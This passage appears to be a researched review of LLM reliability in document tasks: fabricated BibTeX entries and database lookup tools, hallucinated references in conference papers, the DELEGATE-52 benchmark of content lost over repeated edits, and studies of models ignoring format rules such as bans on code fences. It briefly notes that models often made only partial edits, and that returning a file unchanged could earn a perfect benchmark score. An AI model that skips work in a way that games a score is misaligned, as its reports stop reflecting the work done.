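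Such complete substitutions were rare. Of the 1,372 entries with any error, 895 had only one or two wrong fields, and 14 had three or more fields that came from another paper. The remaining 463 had a mixture of errors. The researchers also note that certain fields tend to be wrong together. When the journal or conference was wrong, the DOI was wrong 98% of the time. They think this suggests the model had retrieved the wrong paper, but their count of errors includes omitted fields, and 14 substitutions are far too few to explain the pattern. Many of these entries probably had several fields missing or invented, or mixed details of a preprint with those of the published version.

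### Fetching the record

If a database already holds the right entry, the model does not need to generate it. Rao and Callison-Burch built an open-source tool called clibib, about 230 lines of Python, which fetches the entry in four steps:

1. It determines whether the query is an identifier, such as a DOI or an ISBN, or else a web address or a title.
2. It sends the query to the Zotero Translation Server, software that draws on bibliographic databases such as Crossref and PubMed. An identifier leads to exactly one record.
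3. If the query is a title and several records come back, clibib picks the one whose title shares the most words with the query. If nothing comes back, it tries Crossref directly.
4. The server converts the record to BibTeX, and clibib returns it without filling any gaps.

No language model takes part in these steps. In the experiments, however, a model still wrote the final entry.

The researchers first gave clibib to GPT-5 and Claude as a tool alongside web search. Each model had to find the paper's identifier, call clibib and write out the result. Field accuracy rose from 80.9% to 85.3%. GPT-5 got 69.2% of its entries right in every field, up from 46.1% without the tool, and Claude got 70.4%, up from 53.0%. But 4.8% of the fields that had been correct became wrong.

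They then separated the lookup from the writing. An ordinary program ran clibib and checked that the fetched title resembled the requested paper's, leaving each model's original entry unchanged. The model then received both entries, with instructions to adopt the database's values if the two titles matched. Across all three models, field accuracy rose from 83.6% to 91.5% and perfect entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. Only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct became wrong.

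The program's title check uses a measure called Jaccard similarity. If A and B are the sets of words in the two titles, without common words such as "of", then

    J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

and the program discards the record if J is below 0.3. The two nephroureterectomy titles share "radical" and "nephroureterectomy" out of 11 different words (leaving out "after"), so J is about 0.18, and the program would not accept one paper in place of the other.

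Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the larger gain to separating search from revision, but the program also had another advantage. It looked up each paper by the web address or DOI in the benchmark's own data, whereas the models with clibib as a tool had to find the identifier themselves. The 78.3% is therefore what a lookup can achieve when the right identifier is already known. The situation of a user who has only a title is closer to that in the first experiment.

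The researchers used clibib to build part of their answer key, which could inflate clibib's score. When they repeated the comparison without materials science, the one field where they had no second database to check against, the gain was slightly larger.

The remaining errors had several sources. When the models used clibib as a tool, 11% of lookups found no record, rising to 15% for recent papers and 18% for papers on AI. The models also sometimes dropped a field while merging two entries. The separate lookup fully corrected 58% of the entries with isolated errors, but only 2 of the 14 substituted entries. This may be partly because the instructions told the model to keep its own entry if the titles differed. That rule prevents a wrong record from replacing a correct entry, but it also keeps a substituted entry in place when the lookup finds the right paper.

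### A perfect record of the wrong paper

A program can write the bibliography entries instead of the model. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) connected Claude Sonnet 4.5 to DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The model searches DBLP and passes only its chosen record's key to a program, which fetches the record and saves it to the bibliography file. The model never handles the author names, page numbers or DOI.

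Szeider tested this on 104 deliberately vague citations, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and ran each arrangement three times. The results, in percent, were:

| Result | Web search only | Model searches DBLP and writes the entry | Model searches DBLP, program saves the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect entry | 28.2 | 47.1 | 82.7 |
| Incomplete entry | 16.4 | 36.5 | 0.0 |
| Wrong values | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
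| Nothing found | 30.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Wrong paper | 18.6 | 15.1 | 15.7 |

With web search alone, the model sometimes replaced unfamiliar names with more common ones, such as changing the author name "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad". Access to DBLP stopped these errors, but the model often left out the DOI, volume or pages when it still wrote the entries itself. Saving the entries directly, without having the model write them, fixed these omissions too.

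It did not reduce how often the model chose the wrong paper. About one in six of the records the program saved correctly described a paper other than the one requested. A wrong identifier fetches a complete and accurate record, so checks of the syntax, schema, DOI and author list all succeed. The error shows up only when the record is compared with the original request, but a request like "Chaki ieee25" fits several papers. Szeider ran the tests without a user present and suggests that in practice the model should show the candidates and let the user choose.

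The reverse error can also occur, where a correct identifier is attached to a false description. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes a published reference to a paper on the Self-Refine method that had the correct arXiv identifier but an invented author list and a title extended by "with GPT-4". A check that only follows the identifier confirms the entry because it finds a real paper on the right subject. Replacing the entry with the record fetched for that identifier would repair it.

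### False references in published papers

Errors like these now reach the published literature. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, July 2026) audited papers accepted by three machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and by the computer security conference USENIX Security. The audit used a program called RefChecker, which looks up each reference in several databases and searches the web for those it cannot match. One large scan cost about four cents per paper. The audit counted only references with nonexistent works or substantially wrong author lists, and ignored errors in the year or venue. Roughly one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two likely hallucinated references, though such references usually made up less than 1% of all references.

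GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-generated text and false citations, had reported a lower figure for NeurIPS. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 false references in 53 of the 4,841 papers scanned (1.1%). The company says it found hundreds, so the list is a minimum. Part of the difference is probably because GPTZero staff confirmed each listed case by hand, whereas the RefChecker audit counted likely cases.

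Some of the references are obvious placeholders, including two by "Firstname Lastname and Others". Other incorrect references are harder to notice. One combines the real title of a paper about DeepFM, a method for predicting clicks, with the real authors, year and conference of a different paper, so it describes a paper that doesn't exist.

Counts of this kind depend heavily on the detector. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. A re-audit published in November showed that the detection program had misread the PDFs, for example by joining a DOI to the text after it. İlter then read the references from the papers' source files, checked the doubtful ones by hand, and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%), none of which were among the 939 citations flagged by the first audit.

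RefChecker also raises false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested it on 104 hand-verified references. It caught 32 of the 33 problematic ones but flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. At those rates, a list of 1,000 references with 10 bad ones would produce about 10 correct warnings and 500 false ones. The conference audit used a narrower definition and cannot have counted every such warning, since its rates were usually below 1% of references. But an author who runs the tool on a bibliography should expect to check many warnings by hand.

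*NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the NeurIPS board's response to GPTZero's findings. The board told Fortune that even if 1.1% of the papers had incorrect references because of language models, "the content of the papers themselves are not necessarily invalidated". It suggested that authors might have given a model a partial description of a paper and asked for the BibTeX entry.

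Rao and Callison-Burch's results make that explanation plausible, since about half of the entries they requested for real papers had at least one error. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also surveyed 94 researchers in *GhostCite*, and 41.5% said they copy BibTeX entries without checking them.

The board is right that a wrong page number or co-author doesn't affect a paper's experiments, and a reader can usually still find the cited work. A reference to a nonexistent paper is more serious, because the claim it was meant to support may have no support. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a separate analysis of GPTZero's 100 cases, classed 66% of them as total fabrications, according to Rao and Callison-Burch. A blog post, *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), argues that conferences should treat invented references as seriously as invented experimental results.

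Other conferences have been stricter than the board was in its statement. ICLR treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects papers without review if they contain any. ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 papers that it had already accepted for 2026, according to Badalova and Mayr. ACL decided that these papers would have to go through the normal submission process again.

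## Twenty successive edits to one document: the DELEGATE-52 experiment

Anyone can check a bibliography entry against a database, but an organisation's accounts or a set of film subtitles usually have no outside record to compare with. People also edit such files many times, so a small amount of damage per edit could add up. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026), a Microsoft Research study, measured the total damage over 20 successive edits without preparing a correct answer for any of them. It introduced the DELEGATE-52 benchmark, which covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The name refers to delegated work, in which a user hands over a task and does not closely check the result.

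### An edit and its inverse

The method relies on edits that have an inverse. A model makes a change to a document, and then, in a new session, the same model receives an instruction to undo it. If it does both correctly, the original document comes back. Call the original document s, the model M, the two instructions x₁ and x₂, and the edited document t:

    t = M(s, x₁)
    ŝ = M(t, x₂)
    score = sim(s, ŝ)

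The function sim compares two documents and returns a number from 0 to 1. A perfect model scores 1, and no one has to write a correct version of t for comparison.

A round trip should return the document to its original state, so another can follow it. The main experiment chains ten round trips, or 20 interactions, and compares the document with the original after each round trip. Every interaction is a separate session in which the model is given only the current files and the new instruction. If a record disappears in the third round trip, the model has no earlier copy to restore it from.

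One of the documents is the plain-text ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The forward instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, and the inverse is to merge the files back into one in date order. Here are three entries in that style, constructed for illustration:

    2025-03-02 Pizza for workshop
        Expenses:Food        $48.00
        Assets:Checking     $-48.00

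    2025-03-05 Train to Boston
        Expenses:Travel      $62.00
        Assets:Checking     $-62.00

    2025-03-09 Snacks for workshop
        Expenses:Food        $15.00
        Assets:Checking     $-15.00

A correct split puts the pizza and the snacks in one file and the train in another. Merging the files by date restores the order above. The score falls if the model drops the snacks or copies $48.00 as $84.00 on both lines of the first entry, though accounting software would accept the miscopied entry because it still balances.

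The score misses some mistakes, however. Suppose the model puts the train journey in the food file without changing the entry. The merge then returns the journey to its place between the pizza and the snacks, and the score is perfect, but a treasurer who used the food file would have worked with the wrong total. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that a poor forward edit can earn a high score if it is easy to reverse. They describe the score as a measure of how well content survives cycles of editing, which makes it a weaker measure of the quality of any single edit. Misidentifications like the misplaced journey may therefore be more common than the results suggest.

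The ledger has ten such pairs of instructions. Other edits split the ledger by the person reimbursed, convert its amounts to euros, or rewrite it for Beancount, another plain-text accounting format. Some edits would normally lose information. Re-sorting a document, for example, would lose its original order, so the instructions require the model to record that order in a separate file. The benchmark excludes edits with no clear inverse, such as deleting a section or improving the style.

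A model could also get a perfect score by returning the file unchanged twice. To see how often models skipped all or part of an edit, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. The models attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of the steps, but 16.7% of the steps were only partial attempts. Partial edits are probably easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high.

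### Comparing the content instead of the text

For each field, the researchers wrote a program that parses the document into its parts and compares them. A recipe's score depends 40% on the ingredients, 40% on the steps and 20% on the tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, while writing it as 0.2 kg does not. The researchers also tested each program by removing parts of a document. If K of N parts are missing, the score can be at most

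    1 − K/N

so a ledger that has lost 5 of its 100 transactions scores no more than 95%.

These programs can also clean up small formatting problems, including code fences, before they compare anything. DELEGATE-52 therefore mainly tests for damage to content and provides little evidence about format contamination.

General-purpose measures of similarity were poor substitutes for the specialised scores. Among pairs of documents with similar lengths, where large deletions could not make the difference obvious, GPT-5.4's ratings had a correlation of only 0.47 with them and explained about 22% of the variation. Character-by-character comparison did a little worse. This comparison assumes that the specialised scores are right, but textual similarity was also misleading in the GitBench example.

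### Results for 19 models

The benchmark has 310 documents or small sets of files, each with its own edits. The originals are real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. Alongside each one, the model received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but irrelevant files, called distractors. For the ledger, these include a chart of accounts and the organisation's reimbursement policy. In the main experiment, the models had no tools and wrote out the modified files in full. The table shows the average score, in percent, for 12 of the 19 models.

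| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| o3 | 85.2 | 58.1 | 48.2 |
| o1 | 86.4 | 57.6 | 48.1 |
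| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 30.3 | 11.4 | 10.0 |

After 20 edits, the best three models had lost an average of about 25% of their score, and all 19 models had lost an average of about 50%. IT Brew, a trade publication, reported the first figure as models corrupting data "about one-quarter of the time", which mistakenly suggests that one edit in four goes wrong.

The reasoning models o1 and o3 did no better than GPT-4.1, a conventional model, so the ability to reason at length was not enough to protect a document. Age alone does not explain this, since OpenAI released o3 and GPT-4.1 within days of each other in April 2025. But the models differ in other ways, and the study did not vary reasoning effort within one model, which Yu and colleagues' proposed matched test would require. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best, is also a reasoning model.

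GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip, but Kimi K2.5 was nearly 16 points ahead after ten, so a short test could have been misleading.

The averages also hide large differences between fields. The researchers call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Seventeen of the 19 models met this standard for Python code, the only field in which most of them did. Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in 11 of the 52 fields.

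In a separate analysis of single round trips by GPT-5.2, documents with repeated patterns and many numbers scored higher than prose. But structured records, the category that includes accounting, averaged only 91.5%, compared with 97.3% for science and engineering files. Edits that involved splitting and merging or classification, as the ledger edit does, scored lower than others, although the correlations were very weak (about −0.08). Average scores also fell as edits combined more operations, from 94.0% for one operation to 82.6% for five.

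### Longer documents, irrelevant files and repeated edits

To study the effect of length, the researchers took one document of about 10,000 tokens from each of five fields and made shorter versions of it, keeping the edits the same. After one round trip, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% on the 1,000-token versions and 90.1% on the 10,000-token versions. After ten round trips, the scores were 91.4% and 59.9%, so the gap had grown from about 7 points to more than 30. The individual figures are noisy because there were only five documents at each size, and the 6,000-token versions scored higher than the 1,000-token ones after the first round trip, but the overall trend is large.

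Irrelevant files also did more harm over time. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% with them and 94.7% without them after one round trip, but 71.5% and 77.8% after ten. Removing them raised the final score by about 8 points for GPT-5.2 and 3 for GPT-4.1. These results suggest that giving the model only the files it needs for the edit is an easy precaution.

The damage slowed as the edits continued but did not stop. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first round trip and 0.6 in the tenth. When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4 fell below 60% and GPT-4.1 fell to 33.3%.

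Part of the slowdown comes from the design of the test. The benchmark has 2,125 pairs of instructions for 310 documents, or about seven per document, so most runs of ten round trips include some repeats. In another experiment, the researchers repeated a single edit and its inverse ten times and compared the result with the usual mixture of edits. GPT-5.4 finished at about 87% with the repeated edit and 67% with the mixture. The other three models tested had similar gaps. A model that has handled an edit well once will probably do so again, and repeating a harmful edit can't destroy content that is already gone. A user who asks for the same update every month may therefore see less damage than the main results imply, while one who makes ten different requests may see more.

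### A few large failures

A typical run goes almost perfectly for several round trips and then loses a large part of the document in one, even though the average scores decline gradually. If the damage came from independent slips on single tokens, each rewrite would add a few small errors, and most individual documents would decline gradually too.

Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip. Such failures account for 81% of all the drops in score for GPT-5.4, 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97% for GPT-5 nano. They are also severe. Critical failures cost Gemini 3.1 Pro an average of 19.2 points per run, but only 38.1% of its runs had one. The affected runs therefore lost about

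    19.2 / 0.381 ≈ 50 points

each, sometimes over more than one failure. A single wrong digit would not usually do this. The researchers' labels for what went wrong include truncated output, duplicated content, syntax errors and skipped inverse edits. If a model converts the ledger to euros and then fails to convert it back, for instance, nearly every amount is wrong.

(Not all of the damage is permanent. Gemini's drops add up to 22.2 points per run, but its final score is only 19.1 points below perfect, so some later round trips must have raised the score. One possible reason is that a later rewrite repaired a syntax error.)

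Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in 6.5% of its runs in the first round trip. If every round trip carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one critical failure in ten would be

    1 − (1 − 0.065)^10 ≈ 0.49

The measured share was 38.1%. The next table gives the same calculation for three models, with the expected percentage before the measured one.

| Model | First round trip | After 3 | After 6 | After 10 |
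|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5 | 18 / 16.4 | 33 / 32.1 | 49 / 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7 | 36 / 27.0 | 59 / 43.9 | 77 / 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9 | 36 / 30.1 | 59 / 47.2 | 78 / 55.2 |

For Gemini, the prediction is close for the first six round trips but inaccurate after that, around when edits start to repeat. Among runs that had not yet had a critical failure, the risk of one averaged about 6% per round trip over the first six and about 2% over the last four. Repetition is the obvious explanation, since an edit that the model has already made without a critical failure is less likely to cause one the second time.

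Repetition cannot explain the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because their gaps appear within three round trips, before any edit repeats. A more likely cause is that some documents are much riskier than others. The risky ones fail early, and the runs that remain are mostly the safe ones. Suppose half the documents carry no risk and half carry a risk of 13% per round trip. The average risk in the first round trip is still 6.5%, but the share of runs with a failure after ten is

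    0.5 × (1 − 0.87^10) ≈ 0.38

This happens to match Gemini's final figure, but the same assumption gives 28% after six round trips, when the measured figure was 32.1%. Repetition therefore fits Gemini's timing better, though both effects probably contribute. The published totals cannot separate the two effects. Separating them would require a record of failures for each document, with a new edit in every round trip.

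In either case, a user who checks the first few edits and finds nothing wrong can't assume that later edits will be sound. Claude Opus 4.6 completed its first three round trips without a critical failure in 73% of runs, but about half of all its runs had one by the end.

### Missing records and altered records

The type of damage affects how easily anyone can notice it. The researchers separated deletion from corruption by counting the elements in each document, such as the transactions in a ledger. If the original has n elements, the final version has m, and the score is s, then

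    coverage = min(m/n, 1)
    deletion = 1 − coverage
    corruption = coverage − s

If 95 of 100 transactions remain after the edits and the score is 0.80, deletion accounts for 5 points of the loss and corruption for 15. Only 38 of the 52 fields have elements that can be counted this way. In those fields, deletion caused 70–73% of the damage by the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 nano. It caused only 22–27% of the damage by the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which mostly kept the records but corrupted their contents.

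If a model deletes one transaction and invents another, the count stays the same, so the whole loss is classed as corruption and none of it as deletion. A second analysis, based on labels for individual failures, put deletion at 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o. The difference between strong and weak models is in the same direction as in the count-based analysis, but much smaller.

Shanti Greene, head of data science at the software company AnswerRocket, told IT Brew that companies should run word-count checks on documents that aren't expected to change. Such a check would catch many deletions, but not a $48 payment that has become $84. It is therefore least useful for stronger models, whose errors are mostly of the second kind.

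### Why a basic set of tools made things worse

The researchers also tested four OpenAI models in a harness that let them read, write and delete files, run Python code and declare the task finished. All four did worse with the harness than without it, by an average of about 6 points after 20 interactions, even though tools let a model change one line of a file and leave the rest alone, which should reduce the damage.

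| Model | Score without tools | Score with tools | Edits made only with code | Edits made only by writing files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 45% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 15% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 10% | 75% |

The table suggests one reason. The harness had no tool for replacing a quoted passage, and its writing tool required the full contents of a file, so a model using it to edit a file had to regenerate the unchanged lines, as it did without tools. Models could make narrow changes by running Python instead, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 seldom did, and they lost the most. They are also the oldest of the four models, so how they used tools may not be the only cause.

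With tools, the models also made about 8 to 12 tool calls per task and read two to five times as many input tokens, and language models tend to do worse as their input grows. The harness should have helped in one way, because it listed the distractor files by name only and the models opened between 7% and 22% of them. Without tools, the models had to read every distractor, which lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 6 points, but using the tools still lowered its score overall.

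Another reason, according to Laban and colleagues, is that they left out tasks that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet. Most of their edits can't be done with code alone because they require some understanding of the text, so the benchmark is harder for a model with tools than much routine file editing. The harness also did little to prevent bad edits. It required a model to write something before finishing, but it did not compare the new files with the old ones.

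The paper's abstract states that tools do not improve performance on DELEGATE-52, but the experiment tested only one simple harness, which cannot support so broad a claim. The researchers narrowed the claim in May 2026, after the paper had attracted attention. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) calls the benchmark a stress test and explains that the harness does not represent production systems built for particular kinds of work. According to the post, such systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. That is plausible, since a check after each edit could catch a critical failure before the next edit builds on it, but Microsoft Research gave no scores for such a system.

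The post also notes that the study did not measure whether the models completed their tasks or satisfied users. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19–34% over 20 interactions, and less than 1% on average for Python.

### Newer models and stricter harnesses

All 19 models date from March 2026 or earlier, and scores had been rising quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o finished at 14.7%, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, finished at 71.5%. Models from late 2026 probably do better still, but no DELEGATE-52 scores appear to have been published for them.

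The closest recent evidence comes from a different task, editing audio and video by writing code. *AVCodeEdit* (November 2026), a benchmark for this task, includes a test in which GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash each received three editing goals, one after another, in the same session. By the third round, the models passed only 88–92% of the source-preservation checks they had passed at first. More than 92% of earlier successful edits remained in place.

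The models in this test kept their conversation history and never had to reverse an edit, so the percentages are not comparable with DELEGATE-52's. The results do show that newer models working through code can still damage material they were supposed to leave alone, even within three edits.

A stricter harness may help more than a newer model. In *RevGuard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a harness that saves a change to a LaTeX document only if the change matches an approved preview. In 144 trials, none of the faults they introduced reached the saved files. They did not test the harness on DELEGATE-52, and they note that their results do not establish that the edits were factually correct.

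## Telling the model not to add formatting: what instructions achieve

The easiest safeguard is an instruction in the prompt. GitKraken's prompt for config.yaml asked for only the resolved file, but Claude Fable 5 still put a code fence around its answer. The model did resolve the conflict correctly, which is the harder part of the task.

### Why a capable model misses a simple rule

Part of the explanation is that training for reasoning may not reward clean formatting, so a model can get much better at hard problems without getting better at following format rules. Two studies from May 2025 suggest it can even get worse at following them.

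*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared three reasoning models with the conventional models they were trained from. It tested them on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. A model's score is the percentage of prompts on which it followed every rule.

| Conventional model | Score | Reasoning model trained from it | Score |
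|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 90.4 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 81.0 | s1-32B | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 80.0 | OlympicCoder-32B | 57.1 |

All three reasoning models learned by imitating worked solutions. Such solutions probably contain few instructions about form, so the models may have lost their skill at following those instructions through lack of practice during the new training.

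The researchers then built their own benchmark, MathIF, which adds one, two or three format rules to a mathematics problem. It has 420 prompts, and they ran it on 23 models. The best, Qwen3-14B, followed all the rules in 50.7% of its answers. Extra rules made full compliance much less likely. On prompts with three rules, Qwen3-14B followed 76.9% of the individual rules, and if failures were independent it would follow all three in

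    0.769^3 ≈ 0.45

of its answers. The measured share was 47.9%. A prompt that bans fences, comments and new fields at once faces the same arithmetic.

A more controlled experiment trained one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics in several ways. Worked examples followed by reinforcement learning raised its average mathematics score from 13.6% to 32.8%, but its full compliance on MathIF fell from 16.0% to 7.6%. Compliance fell by about one to two points in three other base models. This experiment is close to the matched test that Yu and colleagues proposed for factual reliability, because the same model got better at mathematics and worse at following instructions.

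Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning traces reduce compliance by putting too much text between the rule and the answer. They found that compliance fell as traces grew longer, but models also write longer traces for harder problems. Qwen3-14B followed all the rules in 71% of its answers to school-level word problems and in 20% of its answers to competition problems, so difficulty could explain much of the pattern. Better evidence is that repeating the rule at the end of the trace raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, though the share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

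*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, which has 1,150 more complicated instructions, mostly by comparing each model's answers with and without a request to reason step by step. With the request, 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval and all did worse on ComplexBench. Llama 3 8B dropped the most on IFEval, from 75.2% to 59.0%.

To find out why, they measured attention, the mechanism that gives each earlier token a weight when a model computes the next one. GPT-4o marked the parts of the prompt that stated a rule. The researchers then averaged the weights on those tokens while the model generated its answer. If C is the set of marked tokens and a_j is the weight on token j, then at each step

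    constraint attention = (1/|C|) × Σ a_j, summed over j in C

This average was usually lower when a reasoning trace came before the answer. That alone is weak evidence, because the attention weights add up to one and a trace adds hundreds of tokens that share them. Stronger evidence comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the average fell further when reasoning led to a broken rule than when it helped. But the study did not test whether raising attention to the rules would restore compliance. It also found no meaningful correlation between the length of the reasoning and compliance, which is evidence against the explanation Fu and colleagues prefer.

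In a manual review, Li and colleagues found that reasoning often helped with structure, including valid JSON, but often hurt by adding explanations that nobody had requested. Their IFEval score can't show whether reasoning adds code fences, because the scoring is designed to ignore Markdown wrappers.

The loss was already small in the strongest models of 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% on IFEval, against 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2% with reasoning and 90.6% without. These studies can't show whether models from late 2026 still lose anything. Fable 5's code fence can't show this either, because it appeared even at low effort.

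### The best results from better prompts

Some format failures happen because the prompt doesn't mention the unwanted formatting. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, asked small models to solve arithmetic word problems and return a JSON object with two fields, `reasoning` and `answer`. An answer counted only if it was both correct and valid JSON. Their first prompt asked for the object and named its fields. Google's Gemma 2-9B put a code fence around every one of its 1,319 test answers and scored 0%, although 88.4% of the answers inside the fences were correct.

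The researchers, who work at the software company Alomana, built a program called AloLab to revise such prompts. Each round has four steps:

1. The target model answers a set of problems.
2. An ordinary program checks whether each answer is valid JSON and correct.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the answers and looks for recurring failures.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrites the prompt to prevent them.

After one round, Gemma's prompt required a raw JSON object with exactly the two named fields, not wrapped in Markdown or code blocks. Gemma's score on the validation problems rose from 0% to about 80%. With the final prompts it averaged 87.4% on the test set, close to the 88.4% of problems it had answered correctly inside code fences, so formatting probably lowered its score very little by then. GPT-4o, which had also put its answers in code fences, went from 0% to 95.2%.

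Galeone and colleagues' claim that nobody could have written the right prompt without observing the model seems too strong, since fences around JSON are a familiar problem and many developers would ban them from the start. Their comparison is also only between a prompt with a ban and one without. Still, it shows that a few specific lines can remove nearly all of one kind of contamination, and that a prompt writer should read some of the model's output before writing those lines.

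In a second case, changing the request itself helped. On harder problems, the first prompt suggested writing expressions in LaTeX, which uses backslashes. JSON also uses the backslash, to mark special characters. A LaTeX command such as `\sqrt` therefore makes the object invalid, while `\frac` can corrupt the text unnoticed, because a JSON parser reads `\f` as a control character and accepts the rest. AloLab changed the prompt to ask Llama 3.1-8B for plain text such as "3/4", rather than for doubled backslashes, and the share of answers that were valid and correct rose from 8.5% to 39.0%.

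Revision can also make a prompt worse. In one of five runs with Qwen 2.5-7B, the share of valid JSON fell to nearly zero after the first rewrite and never recovered. The run finished with the same 74.3% score as the original prompt. When the researchers used the weaker Claude 3 Haiku to revise Llama's prompts, the average score was 61.0% instead of 84.2%, and three of five runs ended below 50%. Anyone who changes a working prompt should test it again on known cases.

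Instructions can also limit how much a model changes. In a study of over-editing in code, telling models to preserve the original code reduced unneeded changes, most of all in reasoning models. This suggests that some over-editing occurs because the request leaves the model free to improve things, and that reasoning models can follow a limit when the prompt states one. For config.yaml, the equivalent instruction would be to change only the port and leave every other line as it is.

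### What remained after an explicit ban

A ban on fences worked less well in a word-guessing game for Android phones. In *Less Is More*, Oliveira (2026) built the game with two models small enough to run on a phone, Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3 0.6B. At first, most answers had a code fence around the JSON. After Oliveira added "No markdown, no code fences" to the prompt, fences still appeared in about 20–30% of calls. The models also translated field names, returning "dicas" instead of "hints" when the game was in Portuguese.

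These figures are one developer's estimates for very small models, so they are weak evidence of the rate in a model like Fable 5. But Oliveira removed the fences and recognised the translated names with a few lines of code, and those remedies don't depend on the model.

The models also chose words of the wrong length in 30–50% of early attempts. Oliveira marked the length rule as critical and added an example of a word the game would reject, which reduced the errors to about 10–15%. The errors stopped only when the game took its words from a prepared list and the model wrote just the hints.

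Larger models also disobey such bans. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, September 2026), a benchmark, tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on writing Markdown documents that contain code examples. The models put a code fence around the whole document in 36.9% of answers when the prompt didn't mention wrapping, and in 19.0% when the prompt forbade it.

The usual remedy is a program that removes the outer fence, but this can fail when the file has fences of its own. Suppose a user asks for a setup guide in Markdown, and the model returns this:

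    ```markdown
    # Server setup

    Save this as config.yaml:

    ```yaml
    server:
      port: 443
    ```

    Then restart the server.
    ```

CommonMark, the standard specification of Markdown, requires a closing fence to consist only of backticks, at least as many as in the opening fence. The first line opens a block with three backticks. The line with "yaml" cannot close that block because it has a label, so it counts as ordinary text. The fence after the port has three backticks and no label, so it closes the outer block. The instruction to restart the server falls outside it, and the last fence opens a new block that is never closed. A program that extracts the first block saves a guide that stops after the port number.

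An outer fence of four backticks would prevent this, because an inner fence of three could not close it. The model has to choose the outer fence's length before it writes the inner fences, but even when the prompt stated how long those would be, eight of the nine models almost never chose a longer outer fence.

Lee and Kang tried three kinds of hint. Without a hint, 96% of the answers had broken boundaries. An example of correct nesting lowered the average by only 8 percentage points, and a general rule that outer fences must be longer than inner ones lowered it by 23. The most specific hint, to use at least four backticks, worked best but still left 65% of the answers broken. That hint would also be wrong for a document that contains a four-backtick fence.

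Six of seven newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, did little better when the prompt required an outer fence, producing broken boundaries in 96–99.7% of their answers. The seventh, Claude Sonnet 5, did so in 34.7%. It chose a safe outer fence 86% of the time when the inner one had three backticks but 6% when it had four, so it had probably learned to use four backticks without learning the general rule. Lee and Kang ran all these models with reasoning off or at a minimum, so the results do not show whether more reasoning would help.

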